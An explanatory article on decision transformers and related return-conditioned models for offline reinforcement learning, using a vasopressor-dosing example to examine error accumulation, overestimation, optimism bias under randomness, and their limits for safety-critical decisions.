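# Decision transformers and other return-conditioned sequence models for control, and their suitability for safety-critical decisions

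## What is learning control from logged data, and when is a decision safety-critical?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, acts, observes what follows, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The field's best-known successes, in board games and video games, came from trial and error on a very large scale. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns to act only from a log, a fixed set of recorded episodes.

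Decision transformers, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, belong to this offline family and are the best-known return-conditioned sequence models. These networks learn from a log to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. The user then runs the model by specifying a high reward. Researchers usually compare decision transformers with two older approaches to the same problem, behaviour cloning and value-based methods, whose weaknesses explain much of the interest in the newer method.

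### The vocabulary, in one dosing record

Suppose a nurse adjusts a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, once an hour for four hours. The designer of the learning system scores each hour +1 if the patient's mean arterial pressure is at least 65 mmHg when the hour ends, and −1 otherwise.

| Hour | Pressure at start | Change to infusion | Pressure at end | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
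| 1 | 54 | start at low dose | 58 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 58 | raise | 67 | +1 | 3 |
| 3 | 67 | hold | 71 | +1 | 2 |
| 4 | 71 | lower | 66 | +1 | 1 |

The four hours form one episode. The state is the pressure at the start of an hour, together with anything else about the patient that matters, and the action is the change to the infusion. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, here 2. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end, so it rises to 3 after the bad first hour. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The staff whose choices were logged also followed a policy, usually called the behaviour policy, even if nobody wrote it down.

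The table is tidier than a real ward. Part of what matters about a patient never reaches the record. The reward is a choice too: nothing in the fifth column counts damage that the drug may do to the kidneys or the fingers, so a policy that maximises this return will ignore it. And the environment is stochastic, meaning that the same dose at the same pressure can lead to different results. For that reason the formal goal is an expectation. A policy π has the value

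J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce.

### Trial and error, and learning from a log

An online learner starts with a poor policy, runs it, measures the reward, adjusts the policy and runs it again, often many thousands of times. Some online methods also reuse experience from earlier policies, but *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) explains that they still need new experience to correct their errors. An offline learner has only a single log to learn from, and its policy is not run until someone puts it to use.

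A system that learns by trial and error makes mistakes as it learns, and in some settings those mistakes are unacceptable. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy, and that using a partially trained one "would be out of the question". Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, makes the same point about robotic surgery, sepsis care and driving, where a single exploratory action may kill. A carmaker cannot have a car brake late on a public road to see what happens, and an army cannot fire on a column of vehicles to learn whether they were ambulances.

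Simulators partly avoid this problem, and research on robots and self-driving cars relies on them heavily, but a policy trained in a simulator inherits the simulator's errors. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of simulators as a sign of how weak offline methods still were in 2020, because in many cases nobody would need to build a simulator by hand if learning from records worked well.

Logs, on the other hand, accumulate anyway. A hospital's treatment histories contain states, the physicians' actions and some measure of outcome, but not the results of actions that nobody took. A learned policy can improve on the behaviour policy only by acting differently in some states, so the learner has to estimate what would have happened under those different actions. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the cases a model is used on resemble those it was trained on. Here the learned policy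 is meant to depart from the training data, and the resulting mismatch is called distributional shift.

### Behaviour cloning and accumulating error

Behaviour cloning fits a model to predict the logged action from the state, treating that action as the correct answer and ignoring the logged rewards. This can work very well when the log comes from experts. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the log is mediocre, the clone often cannot surpass the behaviour policy, the policy that generated the log.

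The method has a second weakness because each action changes the next state. A driver who keeps to the middle of the lane leaves no record of how to get back from the verge. This problem arose in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for how the clone's mistakes can accumulate. If the clone chooses wrongly with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over an episode of T steps can grow as T²ε. At each step, the clone has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. It may then enter states with no counterpart in the log, where the error rate ε no longer applies and the mistakes may continue until the episode ends. For hourly decisions over 100 hours, with an error rate of one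 in a thousand, T²ε is 10. If the error rate stayed the same throughout, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1.

Their remedy, DAgger, runs the clone, asks the expert for the right action in the states the clone reached, adds those answers to the training data and repeats. The extra cost then grows only as uTε, where ε is now measured on the clone's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger is less useful in dangerous work because it needs the half-trained clone to act, which a hospital cannot permit. Also, u is small only where the expert can recover from the mistake within a few steps. In the worst case u grows with T, and DAgger loses its advantage over plain cloning.

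*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that learning from a fixed log does not inherently make the shortfall relative to the expert grow quadratically with episode length. The result assumes that the expert's policy is deterministic, that the model can represent it, that the same parameters are used at every time step, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Under these assumptions, the shortfall grows at most linearly with episode length, and does not grow at all if the total reward available stays fixed. In experiments, clones of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player behaved as predicted.

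Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or an infusion rate. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that even in a system that damps disturbances by itself, a smooth, deterministic clone can make errors in use that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the expert's data. Offline reinforcement learning from expert data alone has the same problem. Committing to several actions at a time helps, as do demonstrations that cover a wide range of states. This theorem does not cover models that also read past steps, as decision transformers do. But where the system itself may be unstable, they show that no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in errors.

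Choosing among a few dose levels is therefore an easier problem than continuous control, provided the assumptions hold. On a hospital ward, the model may not be able to represent the expert's policy, as the assumptions require, because doctors act on things they see that the record omits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy acts on its own.

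### Value-based methods and overestimation

Value-based methods do use the reward column. They estimate, for each state s and action a, the return to expect from taking that action and acting well from then on. This estimate, Q(s, a), builds on itself. For a logged step with reward r and next state s′, the training target is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. In the dosing record, the value of starting a low dose at 54 mmHg is the −1 that followed plus the discounted value of the best action at 58 mmHg.

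The problem arises because the maximum is taken over every dose available at 58 mmHg, including doses that no one in the log ever gave, such as a tenfold dose. The network can only extrapolate the value of that dose, and its estimate may be far too low or far too high. Taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high, so errors that might have cancelled become a steady upward bias. Each update then carries the bias back to earlier steps, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls an overestimation cascade. An online learner would try the tenfold dose, see the result and lower its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try the dose to correct its estimate.

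Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and showed how easily it occurs. They trained two copies of the same algorithm at the same time on identical data from a simulated hopping robot. One copy collected the data by controlling the robot, and the other only received the records. The second copy did much worse in every trial. In another test, the offline learner learned from a million steps recorded from a fully trained expert. It soon began choosing actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

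Several remedies keep the learner close to the log. Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the choice to actions resembling those in the data. Implicit Q-learning, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) summarises it, never queries the value of an action from outside the log. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lowers the suspect estimates instead. To the usual training error it adds the penalty

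α × (average Q of the actions the learned policy favours − average Q of the actions in the log).

Training minimizes this sum, which lowers the values of actions that the policy tends to choose but the log lacks, and raises the values of actions in the log. The number α controls how strong this effect is. If α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy will, with high probability, not exceed its true value.

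A common safeguard against overestimation is to train several value networks and use the lowest estimate. On three hopping-robot logs, this method still overestimated the policy's value by between about 2,500 and 26 trillion, while CQL underestimated it by between 7 and 43.

That is a real improvement, but it falls well short of guaranteeing safety. The bound covers the policy's average value in a state, not the value of every action, and Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis for deep networks to future work. They also prove that the new policy will not do much worse than the behaviour policy on average, but this guarantee weakens when the policy visits states with few examples in the log. A more basic problem is that the penalty measures unfamiliarity rather than danger, so a harmful dose that doctors gave often will keep a high value unless the recorded rewards count against it.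 Decision transformers avoid this particular error because they do not use the maximum, but they depend on the log just as heavily.

### What makes a decision safety-critical

A decision is safety-critical if an error can kill, injure or do permanent damage. Such decisions are hard to learn from logged data because the harm is severe or irreversible, failures are rare in the log, and there is no second attempt. These features all come in degrees. A film recommender has none of them, and a warehouse robot that occasionally crushes a crate has perhaps one.

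Severe or irreversible harm is hard to represent in a sum of rewards. Three good hours can offset a bad one within an episode, and many good episodes can offset a death in the average over patients. The designer can assign a large negative reward to death, but then the learned policy depends on a number that has no obvious right value.

Competent clinicians, drivers and soldiers avoid both failures and the situations that lead to them, so logs of their work contain few examples of either, and few of anyone recovering from such situations. Bad outcomes can still be common where failures are rare. Intensive-care records, for example, contain many deaths, but few that anyone can trace to a particular dose.

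Online learning and DAgger both rely on being able to try again, which some decisions don't allow. A dose that creeps upwards over several hours leaves time for a nurse to step in. A missile in flight may leave no time to intervene, and whatever the developers learn afterwards comes too late for the people it hits. In Ross and colleagues' notation, u is then about as large as it can be, because an expert who takes over at the next step cannot undo the previous action.

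For decisions like these, a good average return is weak evidence that a policy is safe. Suppose two dosing policies are each used on 10,000 patients. Policy A earns a return of 8 with every patient. Policy B earns 10 with 9,990 of them and kills the other ten, for which the designer has set a return of −1,000. Policy A averages 8 and policy B averages 8.99, so a method that maximises expected return prefers B. It would prefer A only if the designer set the penalty for a death above 1,990, and if deaths were ten times rarer, the penalty would have to be about ten times larger. A trial of policy B on a few hundred patients would most likely include no deaths, so it would not reveal the risk.

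Averages also hide differences between training runs. Wanjari reports that CQL scored 82.6 on a hopping-robot log, with a standard deviation of 21 across five runs that differed only in their random seed. On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one. A hospital would install the policy from a single run, and the mean of several runs would not show how well that particular policy performs.

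## How does a decision transformer turn control into prediction?

A decision transformer predicts an action from a state and a return, whereas a value-based method predicts a return from a state and an action. This makes control an ordinary supervised learning problem, because the log records the action taken at every step, which serves as the label.

### Rewards as commands

Two research groups published the idea in December 2019. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed training a network to follow commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". The training examples are labeled in hindsight with what actually happened. If a robot collected 5 points between steps 10 and 30, its action at step 10 becomes an example of how to collect 5 points in 20 steps, whatever goal its controller was pursuing. Every pair of time steps in an episode gives one such example,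 so an episode of 1,000 steps yields about half a million.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working algorithm from the proposal and stated exactly what the network estimates. With a handful of discrete states it is a ratio of two counts:

B(a | s, R, h) = N(s, R, h, a) / N(s, R, h).

The denominator is the number of stretches of the log that start in state s, last h steps and have a total reward of R. The numerator is the number of those stretches that start with action a. Most combinations of s, R and h never occur in a realistic log, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. The model is usually a neural network, although the pseudocode in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) also allows a random forest.

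The aim of learning also changes from finding the policy with the highest expected return to producing whatever return the user specifies, so the user has to request a high return to get one. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not formally maximise expected return.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently developed nearly the same method. They argued that an episode with a mediocre return is a perfect demonstration of how to earn that return, so the learner can use all the data. They found that multiplying the signals inside the network by the target return helped, because it stops the network from ignoring the target. They acknowledged that a significant gap remained between their method and the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. Both groups worked mainly online, running the model with new requests and adding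 the results to the training data.

### From a log to a sequence of tokens

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed logs and used a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They first label every step t of every episode with its return-to-go, R̂ₜ, and then write the episode as a single sequence of returns, states and actions:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T.

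The four-hour dosing record becomes the sequence 2, 54, start at low dose; 3, 58, raise; 2, 67, hold; 1, 71, lower. The sequence omits the rewards, but they can be recovered because each reward equals one return-to-go minus the next. Chen and colleagues chose returns-to-go because the user must be able to state in advance what should follow, which can't be done with past rewards.

Each item in the sequence is a token. The model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers in the original experiments, using a separate learned linear layer for each of the three kinds of token. For video games, a small image-processing network converts the screen instead. The model then adds a second learned vector that represents the time step. The three tokens from one step share this vector, whereas language models number every token separately.

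The transformer receives the last K steps, which makes 3K tokens. In each layer, token i gets a new vector that mixes information from the tokens up to and including itself:

zᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over j ≤ i, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ).

The layer computes the vectors q, k and v from the tokens, and the weight wᵢⱼ is large when qᵢ and kⱼ point in similar directions. The restriction to j ≤ i, called the causal mask, keeps later states and actions out of each prediction.

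During training, the return-to-go token by design gives the model one fact about the future, how much reward the rest of the episode earned. When the model is in use, nobody knows that number, so the user supplies the return they want instead.

The networks are small compared with language models, with three layers for simulated walking robots and six for Atari games. Their input covers only the last K steps, where K was 20 for the robots, 30 for most of the games and 50 for Pong. With hourly records and K = 20, a patient's bad reaction to a drug 21 hours earlier would not affect the next dose unless it still showed in the recent measurements or returns.

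### Training on the actions

At each state token, the model outputs a prediction âₜ of the action that followed. The loss for a stretch of K steps is

L = (1/K) Σ ℓ(aₜ, âₜ).

When the model chooses among fixed options, ℓ is the cross-entropy, −log p(aₜ), where p(aₜ) is the probability the model gave the logged action. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. For continuous actions, ℓ is the squared error (aₜ − âₜ)². Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns, but this did not improve the results, so they trained on the actions alone.

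The choice between the two losses can matter for safety. Schmidhuber describes a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left (action 0) or on the right (action 1). If both actions earned 10 points equally often, a network trained to minimise squared error will output their mean, 0.5, when 10 points are requested, and the robot will steer into the obstacle. Similarly, if half the doctors gave a certain kind of patient a large increase in infusion rate and the other half gave none, the model could output a moderate increase that nobody had tried. A longer history may separate the two kinds of case, and dividing the doses into a few levels and using cross-entropy avoids the averaging.

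In outline, training and use look like this:

```
# Training
repeat:
    take a batch of K-step stretches (R, s, a, t) from the log
    predicted = model(R, s, a, t)      # one action per step
    loss = average error of predicted against a
    adjust the model to reduce the loss

# Use
R = [target return], s = [first state], a = [], t = [1]
until the episode ends:
    action = last prediction of model(R, s, a, t)
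    carry out the action, observe reward r and the new state
    add the action to a and the new state to s
    add (last R - r) to R and the next step number to t
    keep only the last K steps
```

### Running it

Suppose the user sets a target return of 10. The model receives this target and the first state, and outputs an action. The action earns a reward of 3, so the program subtracts 3 and gives the model a target of 7 with the new state. The next action earns 2, and the target becomes 5. This continues until the episode ends. The subtraction keeps the input consistent with the training data, where each return-to-go was the episode's total return minus the rewards already received.

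Negative rewards increase the requested return. If the user of a dosing model requests a return of 4, the maximum possible over four hours, and the first hour's reward is −1, the request for the remaining three hours rises to 5, although the most they can yield is 3. Srivastava and colleagues met this problem in one benchmark, a simulated moon landing, and capped the request at an estimate of the highest achievable return. The pseudocode for the decision transformer has no cap, and a cap of 4 would still exceed what is possible in the remaining three hours. Unlike the decision transformer, upside-down reinforcement learning also gives the model the number of steps remaining.

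The loop is also of little use without a reward at each step. If the only reward is for survival to discharge, the requested return stays the same throughout the admission, and the model has to infer the patient's condition from the measurements alone.

### What the training does not check

Nothing in this procedure tests whether an action causes the return that follows it. Leaving out the history for simplicity, a perfectly trained model gives each action the probability

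P(a | s, R) = P(R | s, a) · β(a | s) / P(R | s),

where β is the behaviour policy. The probability of an action therefore depends on how often it led to the requested return and also on how often the staff chose it.

Suppose the log contains 320 cases with a pressure of 58 mmHg and three hours to go. Nurses raised the dose in 300 of them, and 30 of those patients (10%) went on to a return of 3. Nurses held the dose in the other 20, and 10 of those patients (50%) reached 3. When conditioned on a return of 3, the model raises the dose with probability 75%, because nurses had raised it in 30 of the 40 cases that reached that return. This is a correct prediction of what the nurses did, even though holding the dose was followed by a return of 3 five times as often.

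The success rates of 10% and 50% do not show which action is better either, because the nurses may have held the dose in patients who were already recovering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives two conditions for interpreting a log causally. The observed outcome must result from the actions taken, and the recorded history must account for whatever influenced both the choices and the results. Training a decision transformer does not check whether either condition holds.

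Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the method assumes the actions that preceded an outcome are the right way to bring it about. This is reasonable where the same actions always have the same results, because repeating a successful sequence from the same starting point will succeed again. Most of the benchmarks on which researchers first tested decision transformers are of this kind, or close to it, but on a hospital ward the same actions can have different results.

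### The trajectory transformer

At about the same time, *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) proposed the trajectory transformer, which also treats episodes as sequences but predicts everything in them, including the states and rewards. Prudencio and colleagues distinguish the two models by their training objectives. The trajectory transformer maximises the likelihood of every token, while the decision transformer minimises the error on actions only.

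Janner and colleagues divide each measurement into a fixed number of bins and make every dimension a separate token. A patient's state with 20 measurements, one infusion rate, a reward and a return-to-go would take 23 tokens per step, compared with three in a decision transformer. The finer division lets the model represent complicated distributions over what happens next, but the bins limit its precision.

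The program chooses each action by beam search, a method that language software uses to find likely sentences. It keeps a small number of partial plans, extends each with several continuations that are likely under the model, and retains the plans with the highest total of predicted reward so far and predicted return-to-go. Because plans are ranked this way, the user does not have to specify a target return. The program then carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again.

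This could be useful in dangerous work because each plan comes with a forecast of the states it should lead to, which a person could inspect. In a simulated humanoid, the forecasts looked the same as real movement for 100 steps, while a conventional model's did so for no more than a few dozen. But the search selects among predicted states as well as actions, so it can select a plan because its forecast includes good luck.

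Planning was also slow, taking up to several seconds per action. This is too slow for real-time control of most physical systems but fast enough for a program that advises on hourly doses. For mazes with a reward only at the goal, Janner and colleagues replaced the predicted return-to-go with values from implicit Q-learning. They suggested that combining the idea with value-based methods in this way may be its most practical form.

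### Bootstrapping, discounting and pessimism

Bootstrapping is one of three standard parts of value-based learning that Chen and colleagues hoped to avoid. It means training an estimate on other estimates, as value-based methods do with Q, and it can make training unstable when combined with neural networks and data from another policy. A decision transformer trains on recorded returns, so its targets do not change as it learns.

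A decision transformer also needs no discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size, and Chen and colleagues note that discounting can make a policy short-sighted. Schmidhuber had already objected that discount factors distort the real rewards for mathematical convenience. Avoiding discounting is an advantage for a treatment whose harm appears weeks later, provided that the logged episode is long enough to include the harm.

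The third part is explicit pessimism, such as the penalty that conservative Q-learning uses to lower the values of unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues obtained good results without it. They conjectured that a decision transformer does not need pessimism because it does not optimise against any learned function, whereas value-based methods pick up errors by maximising a learned value function and need pessimism to correct them.

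The conjecture is plausible, and Janner and colleagues make a similar argument for their planner, which considers only actions to which the model assigns high probability. But Chen and colleagues did not test the conjecture separately, and it covers only one kind of error. If a user asks for a return that nobody in the log obtained from a similar state, the network still outputs an action. The method neither penalises this extrapolation nor warns the user about it.

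### How much depends on the transformer

*Decision Transformer* drew attention largely because of its architecture, and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) remarks that upside-down methods have been most successful when combined with transformers on offline data. The evidence that the transformer caused this success is weaker than that remark suggests.

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) replaced the transformer with a network that had two layers of 1,024 units and no memory of earlier steps. The title stands for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", the paper's name for the whole family of methods. The network predicted the action from the current state and the average reward over the remaining steps. On simulated walking and running robots it averaged 54.7, against 57.0 for the decision transformer, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score.

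Changing what the network was conditioned on had a much larger effect. In a set of mazes, their network scored 25.6 when conditioned on return and 53.5 when conditioned on the location of the goal. The decision transformer, conditioned on return, scored 19.8. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete several tasks, the same change raised the score from 1 to 54. The comparison is not entirely even, because conditioning on a goal assumes that the user knows how the reward is defined. Many clinical aims, such as "alive and well in 90 days", cannot be specified as simply as a location in a maze. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches both forms of conditioning.

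An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A simulated character had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the decision transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts and conservative Q-learning in 13.3%. But behaviour cloning trained only on the successful episodes reached 95.1%. Selecting those episodes was apparently enough, and the transformer's ability to connect distant steps added no measurable benefit.

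Some evidence, however, favours a longer history. In Atari games, which Emmons and colleagues did not test, Chen and colleagues found that cutting the history to a single step greatly reduced the score in three games out of four. They suggest that a longer history helps the model to identify which policy produced the actions. As in the games, a single set of measurements from a patient leaves out much of what matters, so a memory of earlier steps may be useful on a ward too. A simpler network with some memory might work as well as a transformer.

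Emmons and colleagues found that a small network's results depended heavily on its size and on dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training to prevent overfitting. They hoped to choose these settings by measuring prediction error on held-out parts of the log, but in the kitchen tasks, networks with almost identical errors differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4. They made their final choices by running the policies in simulators. A hospital with only its records could confirm that two models predict doctors' actions accurately and still not know which would make better decisions.

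### The authors' own warning

Chen and colleagues wrote that, before any real application of their method, it would be important to understand what kinds of error transformers make in sequential decisions and what harm might follow. Their preprint called these questions "underexplored". They also warned that training data can add "destructive biases", especially if developers add data from questionable sources. In the preprint, they also described a risk specific to return conditioning: someone with bad intentions could design the rewards so that a request for a high return produces harmful behaviour. The conference version omits that example but lists the choice of context length and target return among the method's limitations.

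The reward in the dosing record does not account for side effects, so asking for a high return can lead the model to reproduce treatment that kept blood pressure up but harmed the patient, even if no one intended harm.

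## Does asking for a high return produce good decisions when luck matters?

Even when the reward counts everything important, good outcomes sometimes follow bad decisions. A single episode does not show whether a high return came from the action or from luck, such as how the patient responded, what another driver did or how the dice fell.

### What the ideal model computes

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what a return-conditioned model would do with unlimited data and a network able to represent any policy. They arrive at the formula behind the 320 dosing cases, in a form that shows how the model starts from the behaviour policy β and reweights it:

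π(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

The fraction P(R | s, a) / P(R | s) is above 1 for actions that led to R more often than usual in that state, and below 1 for actions that led to it less often. The formula also applies to decision transformers if s includes the history as well as the latest measurements.

A return-conditioned model weights each action by its chance of producing exactly the requested return, R, regardless of the action's other possible outcomes or its average return. A value-based method compares averages, so the two approaches can disagree sharply when an action's outcomes vary widely.

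### The steady action and the gamble

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice. With their parameter ε set to 0.1, a steady action always pays 0.9. A gamble pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.1. The log contains each action equally often, and 5% of all episodes therefore have a return of 1. If the user asks for 1, the formula gives

- steady action: 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0
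- gamble: 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1

The model gambles every time and earns 0.1 on average, when it could have earned 0.9.

The model's choice is correct in one sense, because the user asked for exactly 1 and only the gamble ever returns 1. Asking for 0.9 solves the problem, but the user has to know in advance that 0.9 is the right figure. A common rule of thumb, to ask for the highest return in the log, gives the wrong figure.

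Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, call this tendency optimism bias. In their example, one action pays 10 or −10 and the other pays 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. A decision transformer asked for a return of 10 takes the first action, even though it averages 0 and the second averages 5. The trajectory transformer also takes the first action, because it picks the predicted sequence with the highest return, and in that sequence the first action happens to pay 10.

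### When the outcome is success or failure

A better target does not always help. In the second example, again with ε at 0.1, the only possible outcomes are 1 (success) and 0 (failure). The good action succeeds 90% of the time, but the behaviour policy chose it in only 10% of cases. The bad action succeeds 10% of the time. A log of 1,000 episodes would look like this on average:

| Action | Times logged | Successes | Failures |
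|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Bad | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 successes followed the bad action because people tried it so often. A model asked for success therefore takes each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of cases, well above the 18% in the log but well below the 90% that the good action would achieve. Asking for a return of 0 is worse, because only 10 of the 820 failures followed the good action. The log contains no other returns, so no other target is available.

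Whether a patient survives is an outcome of this kind, and some models trained on sepsis records are conditioned on survival. The effect can be weaker still when most patients survive. Suppose that 90% survive with a rare treatment and 80% with a common one, and that doctors gave the rare treatment to 100 patients in 1,000. Of the 810 survivors, 90 had the rare treatment. A model conditioned on survival will therefore choose it 11% of the time, compared with the doctors' 10%, and a program that always takes the most likely action will never choose it. Conditioning multiplies the odds of a treatment by the ratio of the two survival rates, here 1.125, which is too small to offset the doctors' strong preference for the common treatment.

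If the two groups of patients were alike, comparing their survival rates would show the difference. The log contains this information, but return conditioning uses it poorly.

More data does not help, because both examples assume an unlimited amount. Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. When they increased the training data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, the return-conditioned model did no better.

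### How much randomness the method tolerates

Many environments are nearly deterministic, and for these Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

1. Return coverage: from every starting state, the behaviour policy earns the requested return with probability at least α.
2. Near-determinism: every action in every state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most ε.
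3. Consistency: the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the decision transformer's loop.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, the ideal model's average return falls short of the requested return by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

Suppose that one transition in a thousand is unusual (ε = 0.001) and that one episode in ten earned the requested return (α = 0.1). The bound on the policy's shortfall is then 0.012 × H². Over 20 steps it is 4.8 out of a possible 20, which is useful. Over 100 steps it is 120, which is uninformative because no policy can fall short by more than 100. With these values, the bound is informative for at most 83 steps, or about three and a half days of hourly decisions. If only one episode in a hundred earned the requested return, the limit is nine steps.

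This is a worst-case bound, so when it is too loose to guarantee anything, that is not evidence that a model will fail. In many tasks, one odd transition in a thousand does little damage. But the dependence on ε/α is real. In the success-or-failure example, α is 0.18, the bound is 0.76 and the actual shortfall is 0.5. In the gambling example, making the environment more deterministic does not help, because the gamble then pays off less often and α shrinks along with ε. A more ambitious target also shrinks α, so the guarantee is weakest for the returns users most want to request.

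With no randomness after the starting state, the ideal model is optimal if the user asks for the best achievable return and the log contains episodes that earned it. Value-based methods need neither near-determinism nor a well-chosen target for their guarantees, but they make other assumptions that are harder to check. Return coverage can also require an amount of data that grows exponentially with episode length. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the third assumption to allow stitching, which means combining the good parts of different episodes.

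Intensive care is far from meeting the theorem's conditions, because the effect of a dose varies far too much for ε to be near one in a thousand. A hospital therefore can't use the theorem to conclude that the model will work or that it will fail, and any evidence that the model works must come from elsewhere.

### Retraining on its own results

Upside-down reinforcement learning originally retrained the model repeatedly on its own results. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that this repetition does not remove the effect of luck in a wide class of stochastic environments.

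Their demonstration has two possible end states and two actions. The user asks for either end state equally often, and the matching action reaches it with an adjustable probability, say 60%. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. If this policy generates the training data, some episodes that aim for state 0 land in state 1 by bad luck, and hindsight labelling turns them into examples of how to reach state 1. Of the episodes that end in either state, 40% began with the action that matches the other state. The retrained policy therefore takes the matching action only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Further rounds of relabelling and retraining don't change this rate.

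In general, if two goals require different actions in some state at the last step before the deadline, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal, the policies cannot converge to the best policy. A hospital would be running a similar loop if it regularly retrained a model on records of care that the model had guided.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable answer for almost deterministic environments in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that after any finite number of rounds, the chance of reaching the goal changes continuously as randomness is added to a deterministic environment, so a small enough amount changes it only slightly. The ordinary decision transformer corresponds to a single round. For unlimited rounds, they prove continuity in two special cases, and in general for a variant that mixes some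 random choice into each new policy. That variant closely approximates the online decision transformer, which continues to train while acting.

There is also a stochastic environment in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes performance jump. A safety test in one setting might therefore be a poor guide to performance in an almost identical one. All these results assume a finite number of states, unlimited data and perfect fitting. They also judge the model by how often it achieves the requested return rather than by its average return, and by that measure gambling is the right response to a request for a return of 1.

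### Asking for an average

Schmidhuber reserved the simplest form of upside-down learning for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns in others. Paster and colleagues developed this suggestion into ESPER, a method for fixed logs. They prove that a model can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an episode met the goal gives no extra information about how the environment behaved. A return of 1 in the gambling example fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

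ESPER first trains a network to sort whole episodes into clusters. The training favours clusters that help to predict the actions taken and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the next state. A cluster of lucky episodes would make the next state much easier to predict, so the penalty tends to break it up. ESPER then computes the average return of each cluster and trains an ordinary decision transformer with these averages in place of the actual returns.

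In the success-or-failure example, the ideal clustering would put all the episodes with the good action in one cluster and all those with the bad action in another. The clusters' average returns are 0.9 and 0.1, so a request for 0.9 now selects the good action every time.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks in which the best possible average score is 1. In a gambling task with one safe action, ESPER and conservative Q-learning both scored 1.0, while the decision transformer scored −0.02. In the 2048 puzzle, ESPER scored 0.81, conservative Q-learning 0.70 and the decision transformer 0.57. In Connect Four against an opponent with an occasional weakness, ESPER scored 0.99 and conservative Q-learning 0.61. The decision transformer's Connect Four result is unclear, because the paper's table gives 0.80 but its text says the model could not exceed 0.2. ESPER's average results were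 also usually close to the return requested, which is valuable when nobody can tune the target by trial and error.

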